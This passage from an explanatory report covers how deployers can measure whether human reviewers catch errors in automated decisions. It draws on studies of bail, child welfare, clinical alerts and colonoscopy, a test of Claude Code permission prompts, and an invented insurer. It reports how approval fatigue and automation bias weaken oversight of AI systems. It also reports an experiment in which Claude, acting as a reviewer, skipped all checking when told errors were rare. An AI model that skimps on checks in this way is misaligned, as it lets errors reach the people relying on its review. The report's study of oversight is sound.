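3. Add the defaulters in safe grades to the survivors in risky grades, and divide by the number of borrowers.

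A bank can do this before any borrower has defaulted, which helps with portfolios where defaults are rare. Step 2 implies that missing a defaulter costs more than turning away a sound borrower, in proportion to how rare defaults are. Tasche argues that this roughly matches the economics of lending, since a bank loses much of the loan when a borrower defaults but only the interest when it refuses a sound one.

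If the scores of defaulters and survivors follow normal distributions of equal width whose means are d′ standard deviations apart, the natural error rate is Φ(−d′/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Banks usually express discriminatory power as an accuracy ratio, which is the probability that a random survivor scores higher than a random defaulter, minus the probability of the reverse.

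| Accuracy ratio | Natural error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 31.7% |
| 80% | 18.2% |
| 90% | 12.2% |

A less tidy example with 17 grades gave Tasche broadly similar values.

If experts override only to correct wrong ratings, they can't make more overrides than there are wrong ratings. An override rate above the model's expected error rate therefore means either that the experts replaced some correct ratings or that the model is weaker than the bank believed. The bank has something to fix in both cases, though in a small portfolio the excess could be chance. A rate below the expected error rate may mean that the experts missed errors or that the model is better than expected.

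The invented reviewers Anna and Ben fit this pattern. The model's error rate on the middle group is 8%. Anna overrides 21% of those answers, far above the ceiling, and most of her overrides are mistaken. Ben overrides 6% and misses half of the errors. On the ordinary day described above, the reviewers miss 40% of the errors, and 39% of their overrides are mistaken. The override rate of 2.5% is still just under the 2.6% error rate, because the missed errors only slightly outnumber the mistaken overrides.

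The ceiling is also very high for credit ratings. If 50 of 1,000 borrowers will default and the accuracy ratio is 80%, the natural error rate is 18.2%, which counts about 9 defaulters in safe grades and 173 survivors in risky ones. An expert could override one rating in six at random and stay below that rate. Most of those survivors had risky grades for good reasons and happened not to default, so no expert could have picked them out beforehand. Tasche accepts that experts can't identify most of the misclassified borrowers, so he treats the natural error rate as an upper limit, not a target.

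Banking rules also require more than a count of overrides. Tasche quotes the 2006 framework of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital. The framework required banks using model-based ratings to name the staff who approve overrides and to "identify overrides and separately track their performance". Overrides are usually a minority of ratings, so without separate tracking, good results on the other ratings can hide bad results on the overrides.

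Tasche suggests comparing how well the grades separate defaulters from survivors before and after the overrides. If they separate them less well afterwards, the bank should change its rules on overriding. He also recommends checking the direction of the overrides, because if most of them lower the rating, the model may be underestimating the risk of default. A single case is not enough to judge an override by. Even if an expert moved a borrower from the worst grade to the best and the borrower then defaulted, the default could have been bad luck.

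### Whether the overrides are right

Allegheny County's child welfare hotline provided an unusual chance to see whether staff override the right cases. From August 2016, staff who decided which calls to investigate saw a risk score from 1 to 20. Cases with a high predicted risk of removal from home carried a "mandatory" label, which staff could override only with a supervisor's approval. A software fault fed wrong values, often zeros, into some of the scores. Deliberately showing staff wrong scores in an experiment would have been unethical, but the fault let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) study the effect in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff did. Their data covered 11,802 calls on which staff had a choice.

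Staff investigated 66% of all the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and somewhat less than 34% of the correct ones. In the equation's terms, s was higher than f, but f was also high. Overriding a correct label may not have been a mistake, because the score covered only some kinds of risk and staff also had to consider what the caller said, any recent investigation and the county's resources.

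The result is clearest for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the others. The visits that followed support their choices, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

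De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the staff could still see the correct records that the score should have been based on, and had learned to decide without a score. Staff hired later might do worse. The study also defines an error as a difference from what the model should have displayed, so it shows that people can catch a software fault when they have the right data, which is easier than catching a properly calculated prediction that turns out to be wrong.

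Overrides did less well in hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs and let managers hire against its recommendations. An early version of the study found that the test increased new workers' tenure by about 15%. Among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to override the test more often hired worse workers on average, and those workers left sooner.

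This comparison is between managers, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. A manager who makes many exceptions may make a few good ones, which a ban would also prevent. The firms could see how long their hires stayed, but not how rejected applicants would have done.

### Outcomes seen for only one decision

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The outcome is visible only if the reviewer made a particular decision. In Allegheny, when staff set a call aside, no social worker visited the family. When a court keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have come back for the hearing.

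In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges' legal task was to release most defendants while limiting misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests). An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations, or 18% of all recommendations.

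A judge may override because she wants to release more people than the algorithm's designers did, or because she disagrees about who is risky. Only the second kind of override tests her judgment of risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

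The judge had detained some of that 85%, so how they would have behaved if released is unknown. Depending on whether none or all of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. To narrow this range, the researchers used the fact that, within a given shift, the court assigned defendants to judges almost at random, so the judges saw similar groups of people.

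If a judge releases nearly everyone below a certain risk score, the misconduct rate among those she releases is close to the rate for that whole group. Because defendants were assigned to judges almost at random, that rate applies to other judges' defendants too. Angelova and colleagues had many judges with high release rates. They plotted misconduct against release rates for these judges, drew a line through the points, and extended it to 100% release. They repeated this for different risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

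An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% of the judges (standard error 14 points) did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people the judges released, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone.

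The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so overrides could improve decisions. High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records, so override rates did not distinguish them. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while low-skill judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Low-skill judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

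The estimates depend on how the researchers extended the line. When they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for any behaviour by the remaining defendants, from best to worst, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The judges may also have had other aims, such as preventing violence above all, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. However, these judges usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that typically lasted less than five minutes. Reviewers with more time and better evidence might do better, as the Allegheny staff may have done.

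Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to errors. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Afterwards they went back to normal, and misconduct changed little. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, another study of bail, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. These results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, for instance because a release would be harder to defend if the algorithm had advised against it.

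In the hiring study, more frequent exceptions went with worse results, but among the bail judges, how often they overrode the algorithm didn't predict their results. A deployer can't assume that either pattern holds for its own reviewers, so it has to check the outcomes of their overrides. This is easier for an insurer than for a court, because an investigator can still find out whether a refused claim was payable. The insurer could assign claims to handlers at random, much as the court assigned cases to judges, and fully investigate a random share of each handler's claims, whether paid or refused. It would need many claims per handler, since the bail study had about 600 cases per judge and its estimates for individual judges were still mostly too noisy to use.

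### Abstention rates and drift

The abstention rate is available immediately, before the true answers are known. If the insurer's model starts abstaining on 13% of claims instead of 10%, probably either more of the claims are hard for it or its scores have changed, but the rate alone doesn't show which.

Suppose 2,400 of the 10,000 daily claims are for storm damage, and the model defers 600 of them, or 25%. It defers 400 of the other 7,600, about 5%. If storm claims rise to 4,000 in a storm season while the total stays at 10,000, the model will defer about 1,316 claims a day even if it treats each kind of claim exactly as before. The insurer then needs more handlers, since the present team can clear only 1,100 a day. Deferrals would also reach 1,316 if the mix stayed the same but the model began deferring 38% of storm claims. In that case, something about storm claims or the model has changed,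 and the insurer needs to find out what. A vendor update that lowered every confidence score would also raise the number, as would a deliberate attempt to flood the queue.

To help tell these causes apart, the insurer can record the answer the model would have given on each deferred claim, hide it from the handler, and compare the two decisions afterwards. If we assume for simplicity that handlers are always right, they would normally agree with 73% of the withheld answers. Suppose an update lowers the scores and adds 300 claims from the middle group, where the model is right 92% of the time, to the deferred claims. Agreement would rise to about 77%, a sign that the model is abstaining on claims it could have decided. If the extra 300 were as hard as the usual deferred claims, agreement would stay at 73%.

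A steady abstention rate is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because good forgeries don't lower the model's confidence. If forgeries doubled the error rate in the high-confidence group, the system would make 70 more wrong decisions a day, and the error rate among the claims it decides would rise from 2.6% to 3.3%. A falling abstention rate can be a bad sign, because a model that becomes overconfident abstains less.

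*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes such silent failures, in which a system keeps returning valid-looking answers while its accuracy or fairness gets worse. It reviews 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine of the 78 evaluated it in live use, and 45 included no formal evaluation. There is little evidence on how well any particular alarm works in practice, so a deployer should test its own, for example by replaying records from a period when it knows the model got worse.

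### Control charts

Both rates vary from day to day by chance. A control chart plots a rate over time between an upper and a lower limit, usually set three standard deviations from the average. With an average of 226 overrides among 9,000 claims, the standard deviation is about 15, so the limits are roughly 180 and 270. For an average of 1,000 abstentions among 10,000 claims, the limits are 910 and 1,090. These limits assume that claims arrive independently, but one storm can produce hundreds of similar claims. The insurer should therefore base its limits on how much its own counts have varied over several weeks.

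If reviewers stopped looking closely and overrides dropped to 72 a day, the count would cross the lower limit on the first day. A slow decline is harder to spot, because even if the average slipped to 210, nearly every day would fall within the limits. The insurer can also keep a running total of each day's difference from 226. After 20 days at 210, the total shortfall would be about 320, nearly five times its standard deviation. But neither chart would reveal the problem if the model's errors doubled and reviewers caught half as large a share of them, because the number of overrides would hardly change.

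The insurer also has to keep the number of charts small. A single chart with these limits gives a false alarm about once in 370 days. Fifty charts, for different handlers and types of claim, would give one about once a week, and managers might start to ignore the alarms.

### Breaking the rates down

An overall override rate can also change because the mix of cases changes. The bail judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases. If that share doubled and the judges behaved as before, their overall override rate would rise from about 18% to about 25%, while the rate for each kind of recommendation would stay the same.

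The insurer could therefore calculate override and abstention rates separately for payments and refusals, types of claim, model versions and handlers. It should also calculate them for groups of customers, such as those who file handwritten claims, because decisions for one group can get worse without much change in the overall rates. If a rate rises only after an update, the update is the likely cause. If it rises for one handler who gets the same random mix of claims as the others, the cause is probably the handler, who may have become careless or may be catching errors that the others miss.

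### Random audits

In a random audit, an investigator re-examines randomly chosen cases in full, without knowing what the system or the reviewer decided. Auditing only the overrides would reveal very little at the invented insurer, though deployers may be tempted to do so because overrides are few and each is a visible disagreement.

| Situation (invented figures) | Override rate | Overrides that were justified | Accepted answers that were wrong |
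|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 2.5% | 61% | 1.0% |
| Reviewers stop looking closely | 0.8% | 64% | 2.1% |
| Model gets worse and reviewers catch less | 2.5% | 62% | 3.7% |

The share of overrides that were justified is nearly the same in all three situations, so the insurer can detect that more errors are escaping only by auditing the answers that reviewers accepted. The share would still be useful for retraining the model, because treating all of the ordinary day's overrides as correct would put 88 mistakes into the training data.

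With both audits, the insurer can work out the total number of errors and the share that reviewers catch. On the ordinary day, reviewers accept about 8,774 answers, and an audit finds that about 1.05% of these are wrong, or 92 escaped errors. Adding the 138 justified overrides gives 230 errors in all and a detection rate of 138/230, or 60%. When the reviewers stop looking closely, the total is still 230, but the detection rate falls to 20%. When the model gets worse, the total rises to 460. The insurer can then tell whether to look for the cause in its staff, its model or both.

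If the insurer audits 200 accepted answers a day, it would usually notice a rise from 1.0% to 3.7% within about a day. It would need about 1,000 audits, or five days, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.1%.

The cases to audit have to be chosen at random. If an insurer audits 200 of its 9,000 decided claims and finds 5 errors, those results alone show only that the total number of errors is between 5 and 8,805, because the unaudited claims could all be right or all wrong. Choi and colleagues make this point in general form. Only random selection justifies concluding that the unaudited claims are probably similar. If auditors chose claims that looked suspicious or that customers had complained about, the error rate they found could be far too high, and they could still miss whole categories of error.

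The insurer can audit some groups more heavily, as long as it samples randomly within each group and weights the results by group size. Suppose it audits 100 claims from the high-confidence group and 100 from the middle group. The error rates of 1% and 8% have a simple average of 4.5%, but weighting them by the 7,000 and 2,000 claims in the groups gives the correct 2.6%. This even split happens to be close to the best one, and the resulting estimate is about as precise as one from 260 claims drawn at random from all 9,000.

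Checking equal numbers of answers from each group can also make an estimate less accurate. Choi and colleagues simulated audits that each checked 200 answers by the language model GPT-5.5, grouped by its stated confidence. The estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when they took equal numbers from each group, compared with 2.5 points when they sampled in proportion to group size. Most answers fell into a few confidence groups, so equal sampling wasted checks on small groups that barely affected the total. Stated confidence was badly calibrated for most of the models they tested, but it only had to sort the answers into groups.

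An audit can also miss errors if the investigators rely on the same evidence as the reviewers, since a well-forged invoice may fool both. For at least part of the sample, the insurer's investigators should therefore get evidence from outside the file, for example by asking the repair firm whether it did the work.

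## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

A deployer can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by giving them known errors. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of this kind on the permission prompts in Claude Code. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of the usual prompt. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

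Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including all but 6 of those the testers refused.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its proposed plans. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many users click through the prompts by reflex. That may be so, but most commands are safe, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Users can also reject a plan to ask for changes to it.

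Anthropic published the test to justify making the automated check the default in a product it sells, so it had an interest in a low figure for people. The testers also had little at stake, whereas on their own projects they would have had files to lose and would have known the work well enough to notice a command that didn't belong. The figure could also be too high, because people may take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and a less obvious danger would be easier to miss. The decline over a session is harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If testers who clicked quickly also saw more prompts, they would be overrepresented in the late tests, and part of the decline would come from differences between testers.

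The result still matters because many deployers depend on reviewers without knowing how many errors the reviewers catch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can affect a reviewer from the first case of the day. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives examples of the shortcuts people use. Some users take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, or that a program will do what its plan says.

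A field experiment with consultants suggests how much this can reduce accuracy. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, restates the results from Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task that looked ordinary but that they had chosen because GPT-4 did it badly. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60.0% of those also given an overview of how to prompt it. Both groups with GPT-4 were also faster. Lijo points out that the consultants may have trusted the model too much, or may have checked little because a mistake in an experiment has few consequences for them.

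Approval fatigue builds up with repetition. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity named it as a core weakness of requiring approval for every action. Anthropic's test doesn't show whether fatigue made the testers less able to recognise danger or only less willing to refuse, because it didn't report how often they refused safe commands. Suppose they refused 3% of safe commands early in a session. If that rate stayed the same, the fall in refusals of dangerous commands from 17% to 5% means that sensitivity (d′) dropped from about 0.9 to 0.2. If it instead fell to 0.5%, sensitivity didn't change and the testers only became less willing to refuse. For comparison, the hypothetical reviewers Anna and Ben have a d′ of 2.

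Rare errors are easy to miss, even for a rested reviewer who distrusts the system. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) described this effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Signal detection theory offers one explanation. Suppose a reviewer as skilled as Anna or Ben wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting missed errors and mistaken overrides equally. If half of the outputs are wrong, a reviewer who sets the best bar for overriding catches 84% of the wrong ones. If 8% are wrong, the reviewer catches 41%, and if 1% are wrong, only 10%. Lowering the bar when nearly every output is right would add more mistaken overrides than justified ones. If missed errors are worse for the deployer than mistaken overrides, it has to tell its reviewers so, because a reviewer who counts them equally will set the bar too high.

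Loss of skill takes longer to develop, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the first study of the question in colonoscopy, by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres introduced a tool that helps doctors spot growths in the bowel. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before and the three months after it arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

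The patients seen before and after the tool arrived differed in sex and in their use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for measured differences, but others may remain, and they did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, who notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived. The doctors may have found less because they were busier, not because they had lost skill.

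A newer trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without a detection tool, then with it, then without it again. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
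|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the tool than before getting it. But the interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, which overlaps with the range in the Polish study. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Mitchell and colleagues claim that overseeing a system wears down the abilities that oversight requires. These two studies neither prove this nor rule it out. The doctors in them were also searching for growths themselves, which keeps more of a skill in use than approving prompts does.

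A deployer can design tests to separate the causes, which call for different remedies.

| Cause | What a test would show |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | Reviewers catch more errors if they decide before seeing the system's answer |
| Approval fatigue | Detection falls during a session and recovers after a break |
| Rarity of errors | Detection rises when errors become more common |
| Loss of skill | Reviewers decide cases without the system less well than they used to |

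### What clinical alerts show

Many studies of how people respond to repeated prompts have used hospital software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. The warning is the system's output, and the doctor overrides it by prescribing the drug anyway.

Doctors override most warnings that two drugs may interact. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled studies of these warnings in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. They estimated an override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated the rate at 90%. The studies differed so much that neither average can be used to predict the rate at a particular hospital.

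Many of the overrides were justified. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides from primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals between 2009 and 2011, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. Some of the others put patients at risk of sharp falls in blood pressure or heart damage. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so it may not represent other clinicians. Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%. It depended partly on the type of warning, ranging from 63.4% to 100% for drug allergies and from 0% to 95% for drug interactions. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with 3.2% to over 90% of overrides inappropriate.

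Clinicians in the Harvard practices overrode about 60% of warnings. If 68.2% of those overrides were appropriate, then of every 100 warnings, clinicians rightly dismissed about 41, which suggests a problem with the warnings, and wrongly dismissed about 19, which suggests a problem with how clinicians responded. The detection rate is unknown because nobody checked how many of the 40 accepted warnings should have been overridden.

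An override alone is therefore poor evidence of fatigue. It may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or bad timing, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined software warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 warnings between 2020 and 2024, with no clear trend. They overrode 60% of the warnings for patients with an earlier prescription for such a drug, but about 4% of the others. They may have reasoned that patients with an earlier prescription had already tolerated the drug, rather than dismissing warnings at random out of fatigue.

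### Why a better system may not mean fewer escaped errors

Reviewers may also check less for a good reason, which is that the system has improved. Lijo models a reviewer who balances the time spent checking against the cost of the errors that get through. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong and V the number of minutes the reviewer spends on it. If there is an error, the reviewer needs k minutes on average to find it. The model assumes that the chance of finding it within V minutes is

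s = 1 − exp(−V/k)

The first minutes are therefore the most productive. An error takes R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, and costs L minutes of other people's time if it escapes. One more minute of checking saves, on average,

p × (L − R) × exp(−V/k) / k

minutes, and the reviewer should stop when this falls to one. At that point

p × exp(−V/k) = k / (L − R)

The left-hand side is the share of all outputs that are wrong and escape. The right-hand side doesn't contain p, so this share is the same however good the system is, until the system is so good that checking isn't worthwhile. In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 and L is 600.

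| Outputs that are wrong | Best checking time | Detection rate | Outputs that are wrong and escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

Improving the system from 30% wrong to 1% wrong saves the reviewer 17 minutes per case but doesn't reduce the number of escaped errors. A deployer that sees its detection rate fall after an update can't conclude that its reviewers have become careless without also looking at the escaped errors. It could reduce those by making errors quicker to find. If the reviewer could find an error in half the time, for instance because the screen shows the relevant invoice, the share of escaped errors would halve.

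The result assumes that each output has at most one error that matters, every repair succeeds, and there are no false alarms. It also assumes that the reviewer knows the system's true error rate, sets the checking time in advance, and takes full account of the harm from escaped errors. If the chance of finding an error follows a different curve, the share of escaped errors varies as the system changes. If the reviewer stops at the first error found, slightly more errors escape with a better system (0.84% at an error rate of 2%, compared with 0.60% at 30%).

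Few reviewers bear the full consequences of the errors they miss. Suppose a missed error at the invented insurer loses the company 600 minutes, but the harm to the handler, perhaps an awkward talk with a manager, is equivalent to losing only 60. Checking is then worthwhile for the handler only if more than 10% of answers are wrong, so the handler would not check the middle group, whose error rate is 8%.

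Reviewers may also misjudge the error rate. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who thinks the system is ten times as reliable as it is lets ten times as many errors through. With the numbers above, this saves about 12 minutes of work per case but raises the total loss, which includes both review time and missed errors, by 33.5 minutes. Underestimating the system's reliability by a factor of ten adds only about 7 minutes.

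Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, not people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs containing nine figures from company accounts and could look up each figure. The instructions said that each lookup took 3 minutes and counted each error that got through as 10 hours lost. When told the true error rate, Claude checked more as the rate rose, but it nearly always checked either all nine figures or none. In another test, 30% of the briefs had a wrong figure. When Claude was told this, it let no errors through. When it was told that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

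This supports the prediction about misplaced trust, but only for one model following costs written into its instructions. The experiment could not test the main result, that a constant share of errors escapes, because nine lookups were always enough to find the error. It is still unknown whether people behave as the theory predicts.

### Running a test with seeded cases

Airports test their X-ray screeners by adding images of forbidden items to scans of real bags. The invented insurer could test its claims handlers in a similar way:

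1. Collect claims whose right answers a full investigation has established, including some that the model got wrong and some that it got right.
2. Put a few of them into the ordinary queue each day, with the model's answer and the usual documents on the screen.
3. Record whether the handler overrides the answer, and stop the decision before it triggers a letter or a payment.
4. Calculate s from the wrong answers and f from the right ones.

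Suppose the insurer seeds 200 wrong answers over 20 working days and handlers override 120 of them. The detection rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If the insurer also knows that f is 1%, it can use the earlier formula to estimate the system's error rate from the override rate, which gives a range of about 2.3% to 2.9%. In practice the range would be wider, because f is uncertain too.

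Ten seeded errors a day would hardly change what handlers see, since they already face about 230 real ones. If the insurer instead put 200 seeded errors among 1,000 claims, errors would be so common that handlers might start looking for them, and the test would overstate how well they do on an ordinary day.

The test measures a team's catch rate much better than one person's. With 20 seeded errors per handler, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points, so a handler who catches 10 may be as good as one who catches 14. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the team's rate from 60% to 50%, the insurer needs nearly 400 seeded errors in each of the two periods it compares.

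Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed seeded error could lead to a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that an employer could reuse the results to judge performance. Such reuse could spoil the measurement, because handlers who expect a penalty for each missed error may override anything doubtful, which would raise both s and f.

### Whether seeded errors resemble real ones

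The share of planted errors that a reviewer catches depends on which errors the deployer plants. Most of the recent evidence comes from AI systems that review scientific papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers inserted errors of varying severity into papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. A test with blatant errors would therefore overstate how many errors a reviewer catches in real cases if those cases contain mostly subtle ones.

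In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. For the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors match those in real papers.

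*From Process to Evidence* (2026) uses legal drafting to explain why omissions are hard to catch. A lawyer can check an invented citation against a database, but nothing in a draft points to a relevant case that it leaves out. The lawyer can find that case only by repeating the research. Likewise, a claims handler can't tell from the model's summary that it omits an exclusion in the policy.

Suppose 60% of the invented insurer's real errors are misread documents and 40% are omissions, and handlers catch 80% of the misread documents and 30% of the omissions. The true detection rate is then 60%. Misread documents are easier to fake than omissions, so the insurer might make them 90% of its seeded cases. It would then measure a detection rate of 75% and estimate the system's error rate at 2.0% instead of 2.6%.

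To avoid this, the insurer can take its seeded cases from errors that random audits have found, including those that handlers had accepted. Using only errors that handlers had caught would test them on the kinds they are good at catching. The insurer can then calculate a detection rate for each kind of error and weight the rates by how common each kind is in the audits. The test would still leave out errors that the investigators also miss.

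### Double review and time per case

A second handler can review the same claims without seeing the first one's decisions. This requires no planted errors, although an investigator still has to establish which overrides were justified. Suppose each handler catches 96 of the 160 errors in the middle group, and they have 58 of these in common. The first handler caught 58 of the 96 errors that the second one found, which gives an estimated detection rate of about 60%, in line with the true rate of 96 out of 160.

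The estimate is right only if the two handlers miss errors independently. Suppose that 60 of the 160 errors are forgeries that neither handler can spot, and that each handler catches 96 of the other 100. Both will catch about 92 of the same errors, so the estimated detection rate will be 96%, although each handler catches only 60% of all errors. Double review also adds little protection in this case, because the second handler catches only 4 errors that the first missed, compared with 38 in the first example.

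A second reviewer therefore helps most when they use a different method from the first or have different evidence. The errors that Litvak's AI reviewers caught overlapped only partly, so the group caught 22 more errors than its best member. But Litvak did not count false alarms, which also add up when a deployer combines several reviewers.

Time per case is easy to measure, since most software already records it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the work becomes more complex. Either pattern may mean that reviewers are becoming less attentive. But reviewers also get faster with practice, and in Lijo's model a sensible reviewer spends less time checking a better system. A change in review times is therefore a good reason to run a seeded test, but it can't replace one.

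It may be more informative to record whether the reviewer opened the evidence that would have exposed the error. In Lijo's experiment with misleading error rates, reviewers corrected the figure every time they looked up such evidence, and all 16 errors that got through came from reviews where they never did. But people can open a document without reading it, and may do so more often if they know managers are tracking what they open.

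### What raises the detection rate

Detection tools can help people find more, at least when they are already searching. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found an adenoma in 44.7% of colonoscopies with a detection tool and 36.7% without one. But a three-month trial at Zhou's own hospital showed no significant difference, and in the Norwegian trial only the inexperienced doctors improved.

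These trials compare doctors who have a tool with doctors who don't. To learn whether reviewers are worth having, a deployer would instead need to compare the system's decisions with and without reviewers. A handler who works faster and more accurately with a model may still decide no better than the model alone.

Two methods described earlier look more useful for reviewers of automated decisions. One shows an alert only after the reviewer has formed a view, as the German safety net does. The other asks the reviewer for a preliminary decision before showing the system's answer, which takes longer because the reviewer has to work through each case unaided.

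General warnings look weaker, as Green's evidence on training suggested. Lijo's AI reviewer did little better when instructed to treat claims about the system's track record as unverified. It still let errors through in 17.5% of briefs, and in 26 of 40 reviews it called the claim unverified but checked nothing.

Showing people fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but the clinical studies provide little evidence that it helps them catch more errors. The 2024 analysis of drug warnings found that override rates were high even after adjustments had greatly reduced the number of warnings. Only 5 of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed looked at what happened to patients.

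Mitchell and colleagues list many other remedies, including enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without the system, and an end to productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. They also propose that nobody who benefits when the output is approved should review it. All of these are plausible, but the paper doesn't test them.

A deployer can run its own trial. The invented insurer could randomly assign half of its handlers to decide each claim before seeing the model's answer, then compare the two halves on seeded cases. The trial would need about 360 seeded errors in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in s from 60% to 70%. The insurer would also have to measure f, because the new procedure might make handlers more likely to override the model even when it is right. If f also rose from 1% to 3%, handlers would catch 23 more errors a day but make about 175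 more mistaken overrides.

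## Retraining the system on human corrections

An insurer might use a model to label claims "payable" or "not payable". When a claims handler changes a label, the insurer gets a training example as well as a corrected decision. With only two possible labels, rejecting one shows which the handler thinks is right. If the model had proposed a payment of 800, a rejection alone wouldn't show whether the handler thought 700 or 900 was right. Answers that handlers check and leave unchanged are also evidence, since the handlers presumably find them acceptable.

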